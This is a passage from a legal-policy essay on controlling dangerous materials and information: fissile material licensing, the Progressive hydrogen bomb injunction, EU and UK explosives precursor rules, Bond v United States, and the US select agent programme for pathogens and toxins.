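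The exemptions would help the government at the necessity step because they show that it does not restrict holdings it has no reason to fear. They also continue a policy from 1946, when Congress exempted small amounts of source material from reporting, partly to avoid discouraging independent prospectors. Plutonium has no comparable household exemption.

### Common ownership in Europe

The European Atomic Energy Community, created by the Euratom Treaty of 1957, has kept public ownership of fissile material, which the United States gave up in 1964. Under Article 86 of the treaty, the Community owns the special fissile materials that its members or private companies produce or import, except those outside its inspection system, such as materials for defence. It does not own ordinary uranium ore. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly acquired special fissile material an "unlimited right of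 use and consumption", subject to inspection, health rules and the Community's option to buy.

A French power company does not own the nuclear fuel it uses, whereas an American one can own its fuel but needs a licence to hold it. In practice their positions are mostly the same, because both can use the material, pay for it and must account for it to inspectors. Public ownership matters mainly when something goes wrong. If a company breaks the inspection rules, the European Commission can withdraw its material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission imposed outside administration after a fuel plant at Lingen in Germany mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States in 1990. The company challenged the decision, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 1993.

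### Why have so few holders gone to court?

An American holder of fissile material who claimed only a property right would face rational basis review and almost certainly lose. That discourages lawsuits, but gun owners and programmers have spent decades arguing for stricter judicial review of the rules that affect them, while nuclear licensees have not.

One reason is that there are few holders, and the largest depend on the government. Only two American fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, have licences for Category I quantities, and both make fuel for the Navy. The industry also benefits from federal law. In *Duke Power v Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors challenged the statute that caps a nuclear company's liability for an accident, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap as ordinary economic regulation. In *NRC v Texas* (2025), the state and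 a landowning company challenged a licence for a private store of spent fuel, but lost because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. In both cases the challengers thought the government was too generous to private nuclear companies.

Ordinary people also have almost no use for plutonium. The exemptions cover most of the uses they do have, and hospitals implanted plutonium-powered pacemakers under licence in the 1970s. Hardly anyone has had to give up a hobby, a business or a way of communicating because of these rules, so nobody has had much reason to organise against them.

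The order in which the rules developed may matter just as much. Congress took title to fissile material in 1946, before a civilian industry existed, and compensated the few existing owners. The changes of 1954 and 1964 then gave companies new rights. A licence looks like a privilege to someone who could not previously own the material. A government that licensed an object already in wide private use would not have this advantage, because existing owners would see the licence as a loss.

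Physics only partly explains the limits. In 1946 the connection was direct, because the Commission was not allowed to give any applicant enough material for a bomb. Today's categories still follow the same idea, but the 5,000-gram threshold is a round number, and the duty to have a licence begins far below any quantity that could explode. Physics explains why duties become stricter as holdings grow, but even the first few grams are licensed because small amounts can be combined or stolen.

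Companies do go to court when a threshold is less clearly connected to danger. Under the 1954 Act, a reactor needs a licence if it uses special nuclear material in a quantity significant for national security, or in a way that affects public health and safety. In December 2024 Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company developing small reactors, sued the NRC, arguing that some reactors are too small and safe to meet either condition. They based their argument on the wording of the statute, not on a constitutional right to a reactor.

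Hiroshima had shown how much harm an atomic bomb could do, so nobody who challenged the 1946 Act could have called the danger conjectural. But that bomb was the product of an enormous state project. No private person is known to have built one from stolen or purchased material, so the likelihood of that happening has always been a matter of judgment.

Fissile material had few holders and no ordinary uses, and the government began with a monopoly on it, so nobody sued. The government would probably have won such a suit even under a demanding test, because of the material's physics and the harm it had been shown to cause.

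### The hydrogen bomb article

The same statutes also control information, and the government did face a determined opponent over that control. The 1954 Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or its use to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. The definition applies no matter who discovered the information. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government described such data as "classified at birth", even if a private author had worked it out himself. Lawyers call this the born-secret doctrine.

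In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the technical details. Morland and his editors argued that the contents were already public, and wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which allows injunctions and makes it a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

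The government first had to deal with *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In an opinion only a few sentences long, the Court held that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint and that the government had not overcome it. The justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. Black and Douglas would have allowed no such order against the press. Brennan rejected orders based on "surmise or conjecture" and wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause a disaster comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He left open whether information that would set off a nuclear holocaust could qualify in peacetime.

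Stewart's opinion, which White joined, used the test that direct, immediate and irreparable damage must "surely" follow. White added that Congress had not authorised an injunction, and that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication.

District Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction against the technical parts of the article. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", and that a country would still need a large industrial base and talented scientists. But he found important concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he thought putting scattered facts together correctly took skill. He believed the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner.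 He did not think readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they threatened security, and no statute had authorised an injunction. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This "disparity of risk", as he called it, was central to his decision.

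The reasoning is understandable, but it fits the 1971 standard poorly. Warren formally found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but the damage he had in mind was other countries acquiring hydrogen bombs faster, and he said only that the article "could" help them do so. Several more things would have had to happen before anyone died. Stewart's "surely" and Brennan's "inevitably" seem to rule out such a chain of events. In effect, Warren accepted a lower probability because the possible harm was so large, and none of the 1971 opinions he had to satisfy clearly allowed that.

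Warren's point about the statute is stronger, since White had stressed the absence of one. But Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids, and Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without the Act.

The judge was uneasy about the result, which to his knowledge was the first prior restraint of its kind against an American publication. He noted that intelligent and patriotic experts disagreed. He offered to appoint five mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, but the parties did not accept. The Federation also warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could raise the same conflict.

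No higher court decided whether Warren was right. In September 1979 the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published a letter containing much of the information, and the injunction no longer had a purpose. The government dropped the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story. Mark and Scher describe the ruling as the only one to address born secrets directly. The ruling is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's preliminary order and binds no other court.

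### Controlling a material and controlling knowledge

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a private party who wants plutonium must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and can't take delivery until it approves. The First Amendment reverses the burden for the Act's limits on publishing nuclear information, so a person can publish unless the government persuades a judge to intervene.

Measuring a material by quantity also lets regulators write proportionate rules for it. The NRC can ignore a thorium gas mantle, ask for records on a gram of plutonium and require armed guards for two kilograms. Information has no equivalent scale. The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on its subjects, and officials narrow it by declassifying topics, not by exempting small amounts. Warren worried most that a skilled writer could combine harmless fragments into something dangerous. The NRC's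 formula handles the same problem for materials by adding up the amounts, which can't be done with ideas.

If a licensee breaks the rules, inspectors can also find the plutonium, weigh it and remove it, but no order could have recovered the information from the *Press Connection*'s readers after it printed its letter. Enforcing secrecy can even spread the secret. When the government sued *The Progressive*, it publicly confirmed that parts of the article were accurate, and Warren gave more detail in his published findings. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors face the same difficulty after a leak, since a public trial may reveal more classified information. Ben-Ami Kadish was arrested in 2008 over documents he had given to an Israeli agent, which included restricted nuclear data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

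Secrecy can work when few people know something and they agree to keep quiet. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard held back important papers from 1940 onwards, before any law required it. One contained a measurement that German scientists got wrong, which sent their reactor research in a less promising direction. Morland, by contrast, was an outsider with no security clearance, and he disagreed with the policy.

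The law also gives the government more room to punish a disclosure than to prevent one. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. The difference between punishment and prevention matters to Mark and Scher's proposal to classify some AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. But the nuclear precedent is stronger for controlling a material than for stopping a publication, because the government has routinely licensed fissile material for seventy years and its injunction against a publication lasted about six months.

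## How is the public's access to chemical precursors restricted?

Disinfectants, carpet cleaners and nail polish removers contain low concentrations of explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make bombs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018). Factories use higher concentrations to treat metal and make medicines. Licensing every buyer would burden millions of harmless customers to hinder a few bomb-makers. The main European law therefore restricts high concentrations of a few substances, leaves low concentrations on open sale and relies on sellers to notice suspicious customers.

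### The ban and the licence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, restricts nine substances. Members of the public may not buy, import, keep or use any of them above a set concentration without a licence. Each country may decide whether to offer licences, but only for four of the nine substances and only up to a second, higher concentration.

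| Substance | Open to the public up to (by weight) | Open to licence holders up to |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12% | 35% |
| Nitric acid | 3% | 10% |
| Sulphuric acid | 15% | 40% |
| Nitromethane | 16% | 100% |
| Ammonium nitrate | 16% nitrogen content | No licence possible |
| Sodium and potassium chlorates and perchlorates (four substances) | 40% | No licence possible |

If a country issues licences, its officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical for a legitimate use, and whether a weaker solution or a different substance would do. They must also consider the applicant's storage plans and background, including any convictions elsewhere in the EU. They must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the use is legitimate, and need not prove that the applicant is dangerous. A licence lasts for three years at most, the fee can't exceed the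 cost of processing the application, and national law must provide an appeal.

The necessity step is normally used to test whether the government could achieve its aim with a milder measure. When an official asks about weaker solutions, the applicant's choice of product is tested instead. Someone who wants to clean a patio will usually be able to do it with a weaker solution.

Most EU member states have not offered licences. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a prohibition in 16 member states, including France, Italy and Poland, and a licensing regime in eight. Sweden licenses four substances and Portugal only one. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the list names the national statutes but not the approach they take. A hobbyist's access to strong hydrogen peroxide can therefore depend on which country they live in, even though the regulation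 was partly meant to make national rules more alike.

People who already owned restricted chemicals had until February 2022, a year after the rules took effect, to use them up or get rid of them. This was harsher than the EU's firearms rules, which let countries allow existing owners to keep their guns, but a bottle of acid is cheap and its owner could use it up before the deadline.

### Professional users and the duty to report

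The ban does not apply to professional users, who need no licence. These are people or organisations with a demonstrable need for the chemical in their trade, business or profession. A part-time farmer qualifies, however small the farm, but a company that wants a chemical for a purpose unrelated to its business counts as a member of the public.

Sellers must distinguish professional customers from members of the public. They must ask a professional customer for proof of identity, business details and the intended use, and then judge whether that use fits the business. They can skip these checks if they made them within the past year and the new order is similar to earlier ones. Sellers must keep the records for 18 months, and inspectors and police can ask to see them.

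This exemption is probably the easiest part of the system to abuse. The European Commission found that some recent attackers had bought precursors by falsely claiming to be professionals. The previous regulation, from 2013, did not define a professional user, and sellers were unsure how to check whether a buyer was one. The new rules specify what sellers must ask, but a buyer with a registered company and a believable false story might still deceive them.

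The reporting duty covers the nine restricted substances and nine others that anyone can buy at any strength, such as acetone. A transaction is suspicious if the seller has reasonable grounds to think the chemical is meant for an illegal explosive. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale, but must report it either way to a national contact point within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours, as must licence holders who lose restricted chemicals.

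Online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions too. They must help the sellers on their sites check customers' licences, but do not have to check the licences themselves. The European Union specified that these duties should not amount to general monitoring, and that a marketplace with reasonable detection procedures would not be liable for suspicious transactions it missed.

The regulation's preamble acknowledges that passing on customers' details interferes with their rights to private life and data protection. But the authorities automatically receive only the suspicious cases, and most buyers of nail polish remover leave no record under these rules. The reporting duty is therefore much easier to defend than the Russian law at issue in Podchasov, which required services to store everyone's messages.

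### Why legislators rejected milder options

The regulation addresses proportionality directly in only one sentence, which states that it "does not go beyond what is necessary". Other parts of the preamble explain how legislators chose the measure for each substance. They considered the threat it posed, the volume of trade, and whether they could find a concentration that still suited ordinary purposes but made misuse significantly less likely. They judged that above the upper limits, the risk outweighed the "negligible" legitimate use, because weaker solutions or other products could do the same job.

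According to the European Commission, only about 0.5% of the sulphuric acid sold in the EU went to the general public, so a restriction would affect little of the trade. The Commission also reported that twenty member states had already banned public access to chlorates and perchlorates, and that the eight that offered licences for them had seen virtually no demand.

The Commission considered two milder options. One was to keep the 2013 regulation and improve its application through guidelines, workshops, expert groups and voluntary talks with online companies. The Commission accepted that voluntary efforts had "markedly contributed" to the existing controls, though only a few countries and companies had made them. But this option would have left strong sulphuric acid on sale to the public, even though attackers had recently used it.

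The other was registration, which the 2013 regulation allowed for three substances. A customer could buy them without a licence if the seller recorded the sale. The Commission proposed to end this because terrorists, especially those planning to die, were willing to give their real names. After attacks, investigators had reportedly found many of the attackers on the registers. A court would want this kind of evidence at the necessity step, because it comes from several countries that had tried the milder measure. It also suggests that identity checks on cloud customers may not be enough. A challenger could still reply that registration failed partly because the police did not get the lists in time, and that faster sharing might have fixed it.

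The Commission also considered the stricter option of abolishing licences, but decided that this would be "too radical" because licensing balanced legitimate use against protection. The support for that view was thin. Six national authorities, 60% of those counted, had called licensing an efficient and preferred way to limit availability, but they were judging systems that their own governments had chosen.

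Parliament and the member states then softened the plan. The Commission had proposed an upper limit of 40% for nitromethane, but the final regulation lets a licence holder buy it pure. The Commission had also asked for the power to add substances to the restricted list by itself, but this still requires legislation. It may adjust the concentration limits and add to the list of reportable substances. In the meantime, a member state can restrict a substance on its own territory if it has reasonable grounds, subject to the Commission's review.

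The regulation would very probably survive the EU Court of Justice's lenient review, because it exempts low-concentration products and professional users, and the EU legislature could point to years of experience with less restrictive rules.

### Have the controls worked?

The 2013 regulation took effect in September 2014. The European Commission evaluated it before proposing the replacement and found that fewer precursors were on the market. Some sellers had withdrawn products, and people in some licensing countries had trouble finding restricted chemicals. Some countries also reported a significant fall in police cases involving precursors. In 2015 a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped the police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt.

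Deaths from attacks with explosives rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, just after the EU rules came in. In several cases the attackers had obtained regulated chemicals legally, or at least without stealing them. One group had ordered unrestricted precursors online from different addresses. These failures don't prove that the rules were useless, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without them. Enforcement was also patchy. At the start of 2017, the European Commission counted only 23 of the then 28 member states as fully compliant.

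A court that examined the evidence closely would find some of it weak. The Commission gave few details of particular incidents, because they might expose vulnerabilities or endanger investigations. It also overstated its case by listing the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the Paris attacks of 2015 among attacks with homemade explosives. The Madrid bombers used dynamite from a mine, and gunfire killed most of the victims in Paris. The link between precursors and real attacks is well established even without Madrid. But the evaluation could not show how much the restrictions had reduced the danger, which is what matters when a judge weighs a measure's contribution to its aim.

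Better evidence on that question comes from illegal drugs. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the sudden loss of supply as a natural experiment, comparing monthly data, mostly from California, from before and after it. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

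The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. The initial change was so abrupt that it is hard to attribute to anything except the shutdown, but the recovery shows how quickly producers found other sources.

The same two economists and a colleague, Weinberg, later studied state laws that limited shop sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014), they estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. The limits mostly hurt small local producers, and large suppliers could make up the difference.

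A drug maker needs a constant supply of precursors and has profits to pay for new sources, while a bomber may need only a single batch. A shortage of a few months could therefore prevent an attack if the plotters gave up or drew attention to themselves while searching. But someone who needs so little is also harder to cut off, and may succeed by buying from one careless shop.

Substitution is a problem in both fields. The European Union recognised in the 2019 regulation that criminals can quickly switch substances. Drug producers have gone further and turned to what officials call designer precursors, chemicals with no known legitimate use outside research. The European Commission says criminal networks increasingly use them to get round existing controls. In November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament voted by 85 to four for draft rules that would ban these chemicals and make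 online marketplaces verify sellers' authorisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Such a ban is easier to justify than restricting another common household product, because it would barely affect the public.

The explosives regulation may also soon expand to other high-risk chemicals that attackers might use, under a July 2024 Commission plan reproduced in Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. In a public consultation that closed in June 2025, officials asked how serious the threat from alternative precursors was and how the rules affected fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. The regulation required a full evaluation by February 2026. That month, the Commission said in its counter-terrorism agenda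 that it was still reviewing the rules.

### Britain's licence and America's lapsed programme

Great Britain has a single licensing system for explosives precursors and poisons, under the Poisons Act 1972. Parliament reshaped the Act in 2015, and the government tightened the rules in October 2023. Members of the public need a Home Office licence to acquire, import, possess or use a regulated substance, and can be imprisoned for up to two years for possessing one without a licence. When deciding whether to grant a licence, ministers must consider much the same things as officials elsewhere in Europe, including intended use, alternatives and storage. They must also consider any danger to public safety and whether the applicant is a "fit and proper person", which gives them more grounds to refuse.

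The 2023 changes added substances such as strong hydrochloric acid and introduced a 24-hour deadline for reporting suspicious transactions. Northern Ireland has separate regulations from 2014, which require the government to review them periodically. The Northern Ireland Office published its latest *Review of the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* in May 2026. This duty helps a government in court because it can show that it regularly checks whether the restriction is still needed.

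The United States has regulated the sites that hold dangerous chemicals more than the people who buy them. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress first authorised in 2006, a site had to tell the Department of Homeland Security if it held more than a threshold amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department ranked the sites by risk, and the roughly 3,200 riskiest had to adopt security plans and check their staff against a terrorist watchlist. These rules did not stop members of the public from buying bottles of strong hydrogen peroxide.

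The programme had an expiry date, which Congress had extended several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Officials could no longer inspect sites or enforce security plans, and they stopped vetting workers' names. Two years later Congress had still not revived the programme, so the government could only offer help to companies that wanted it. Expiry dates can help keep restrictions proportionate by making legislators reconsider them, but this programme ended despite overwhelming support in the House because the Senate never voted on the extension.

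American controls on retail buyers are even patchier. In 2007, twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress ordered a registration system for buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them. The main federal check on retail buyers is aimed at drug production. Since 2006, customers have had to show identification and sign a logbook to buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, and can buy only limited amounts. The EU abandoned this kind of registration for explosives precursors, but it may work better for drugs because drug producers, unlike suicide bombers, have to keep buying.

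### Vinegar, goldfish and a chemical weapons law

In 1998 Congress passed one very broad law on private chemicals, which the Supreme Court refused to read literally. The law implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and makes it a crime to possess or use a chemical weapon. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, in any quantity, unless the person intends to use it for a permitted purpose such as industry, research or another peaceful activity.

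*Bond v United States* (2014) concerned Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. Over several months, Bond put irritant chemicals on the friend's car, letterbox and front door. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on one thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act, and she received six years in prison.

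All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the states normally deal with local assaults and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants federal law to take over that role. The statute's wording seemed to fit Bond's conduct, but he thought it was ambiguous because of its extreme breadth, the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and the treaty's focus on war and terrorism. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who thought of killing the children's goldfish with a little vinegar would be committing a serious federal crime. He concluded that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard".

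Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the Chief Justice had invented the ambiguity. In his view, the Act plainly covered what Bond had done, and the Court should have decided the constitutional question and held that Congress had no power to punish it. His criticism has force because the definition covers "any" toxic chemical. But the majority's approach had the practical advantage of leaving the Act intact for use against the terrorists and assassins Congress had in mind.

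The Court reached this result without applying any level of scrutiny, and it never asked whether Bond had a right to her chemicals or whether a narrower law would have worked as well. An owner covered by a sweeping security statute can make the same argument before raising any constitutional right. The argument works only where the law is broad enough to produce absurd results and intrudes on matters that states usually handle. A statute that named nine substances and gave a percentage for each would leave a judge much less to interpret.

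## How is possession of dangerous pathogens and toxins controlled?

American law controls dangerous pathogens and toxins mainly through a published list, so it leaves judges less to interpret than the chemical weapons statute did in Carol Anne Bond's case. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen or toxin, called a select agent, must register with the federal government, and everyone who handles it must first pass a security check. The rules began in the 1990s as a control on shipments. Congress extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

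### From shipments to possession

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris of Ohio ordered plague bacteria from a national collection of microbes, using faxed false paperwork that presented his home as a laboratory. Harris had trained in microbiology and was linked to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. The collection sent him three vials. It grew suspicious when he called to complain about the delay, and police later found the vials, unopened, in his car. As Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*, no law prohibited Harris from acquiring the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the first controls.

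Congress adopted the committee's framework in 1996. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before they sent or received any of 42 agents and toxins. A laboratory that already held an agent and did not transfer it did not have to report it. That gap became obvious in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, and the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

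The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. It also barred certain categories of people from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required registration for possession as well as transfer. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC, set the first detailed standards in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002).

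Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison. Unjustified possession of any agent, listed or not, carries up to ten. A separate law forbids anyone to possess the smallpox virus except under the health secretary's authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Hardly anyone has a reason to object to this outright ban, since the virus no longer exists outside laboratories.

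Criminal penalties that depend on a list must cite it accurately. In 2004 Congress defined the offence by citing particular sections of the regulations, but the final version, issued a few months later, put much of the list under a different section number. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing unregistered ricin because of this mismatch. Congress corrected the reference the following year.

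### What is on the list

The CDC and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The health department's part of the list has 44 entries, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola and ricin, and the Agriculture Department keeps other lists for diseases of livestock and crops. To list an agent that threatens people, officials must consider its effects on health, how contagious it is and whether vaccines or treatments exist, according to the U.S. Code. For the agricultural lists, they also consider economic damage.

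The health secretary must review the list at least every two years, but revisions can take longer. The latest revision drew on proposals from 2020 and 2024 and took effect in January 2025. It removed five agents, three of them species of *Brucella*, and moved Nipah virus into the strictest tier, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). After public comment, officials dropped a plan to relax the rules for the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin. The three *Brucella* species had been the most commonly registered agents on the CDC's side of the programme, so some laboratories probably no longer have to register.

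These reviews would help the government at the necessity step, as Northern Ireland's reviews of its precursor rules do. The exclusions would help too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* excludes agents in their natural surroundings, so a landowner commits no offence if a plague-infected rodent lives on the land. It also excludes dead organisms, and a scientist can ask officials to exclude a weakened strain.

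The regulations exempt small quantities of toxins from registration. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, may control up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, 500 milligrams of saxitoxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin without registering. The same limits apply to doctors, vets, manufacturers and distributors. Anyone who transfers an exempt amount must still record who is receiving it and why, and report suspicious activity.

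The toxin limits are looser in one way than the American rules on plutonium and enriched uranium, because each toxin has its own limit, while the nuclear rules add different materials together. The toxin limits also apply to each investigator separately, so a university with several investigators could hold several times the amount without registering. Pathogens have no minimum quantity for registration, because living organisms multiply.

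### Who may hold an agent

Registration covers one site, named agents and specified activities, and lasts for at most three years. The applicant must appoint a responsible official and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. Inspectors can visit without warning and copy any relevant records. A few experiments that could make an agent more dangerous need separate approval, and the regulations set no deadline for that decision. The lack of a deadline would be a serious defect if courts treated an experiment as speech, because a short, fixed time limit was one of the safeguards in *Freedman v Maryland*.

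Each person who could gain possession of an agent also needs approval, after what the law calls a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The check is partly a matter of fixed categories. The law bars anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has been convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
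- has been committed to a mental institution or found mentally incompetent by an official body
- is a national of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent resident
- acts for the government of such a country
- has been dishonourably discharged from the armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation.

Most of these restrictions resemble the federal categories of people who may not own guns. They are easy to apply but crude. A scientist with a thirty-year-old fraud conviction is barred for life, even if the judge imposed no prison sentence, because the test is the sentence the crime *could* have carried. An Iranian researcher on a work visa is barred even if nobody suspects her of anything. A European court would probably ask the government to explain both results, as the House of Lords did when it condemned the detention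 of foreign terrorist suspects in the Belmarsh case. An American court would normally accept them if the classification were rational, although courts sometimes review distinctions between citizens and foreigners more closely.

Officials may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, or anyone else if they decide this is necessary for public health and safety. A refused individual has 180 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, and a refused laboratory has 30 days, but the refusal stands in the meantime. The secretary's decision is final within the department, so the applicant can then go to court. But the secretary may consider evidence that the applicant never sees, if disclosing it could harm national security or an investigation. Bank Mellat won part of its case because it had no chance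 to reply before the Treasury acted, and an applicant who can reply only to the evidence she knows about is not much better off.

The Federal Select Agent Program rarely refuses people access. In 2024, the latest year with an annual report, it had 230 registered entities and 8,902 people with active security assessments, and it refused access to 18 people. About a third of the entities were academic, and 17% were commercial. Officials carried out 196 inspections. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations, though two entities were on corrective plans. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the missing material in the other case was found.

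The programme was much larger at the end of 2012, when it covered more than 400 facilities and over 13,000 people, by Morse's count. Some of the decline may be due to changes in the list and in research funding, and some to laboratories deciding that the work was no longer worth the trouble.

### A stricter tier

Until 2012 the same rules applied to every select agent, although some were far more suitable as weapons than others. A federal advisory board recommended in 2009 that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. President Obama ordered the change in 2010, and HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) created Tier 1 for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Tier 1 now includes the agents that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. Just over half of the registered entities in 2024 had permission to hold at least one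 Tier 1 agent.

Laboratories holding Tier 1 agents must protect them with at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. The laboratory must also assess each worker's suitability before granting access, continue assessing it afterwards, and require staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

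A court would hope to find this division by danger at the necessity step. But the division came ten years after the possession rules, largely because scientists complained. A court reviewing the original regime in 2005 would have had to decide whether a single standard for all agents was excessive before the government had any experience with a graded one.

### What the rules cost

The best-known attempt to measure the burden of the new laws compared research published before and after them. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus and compared the totals with US research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a control. The last column of the table is calculated from the figures Morse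 reports.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on the control organism, *Klebsiella*, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen by the same proportion, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

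Even those figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Government funding for biodefence also rose sharply after 2001. A field whose funding suddenly jumps may well produce fewer papers per dollar, especially if some of the money goes to new buildings or vaccine development. A single bacterium is a weak control for all these factors. Morse helped to design the original rules, but his objections are sound.

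Other results were better than critics had predicted. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. New authors entered the field, though more of them also left it. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists increased in Ebola research. It fell in anthrax research, but only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the access rules should have had the least effect.

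Surveys measure the burden more directly. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the individual security check as the most effective part of the rules. The survey presumably did not include researchers who had already given up the work.

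Newer evidence is mostly qualitative. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) offers a framework for tracing how direct costs lead to indirect ones and eventually undermine the country's biodefence, and applies it to the select agent rules. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* argues that, after more than ten years, it is time to evaluate how France's rules, which are stricter still and carry criminal penalties, have affected anthrax research. A judge weighing these regimes today would know that they impose costs but would not have a reliable estimate of how large those costs are.

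### The anthrax letters and the authorised insider

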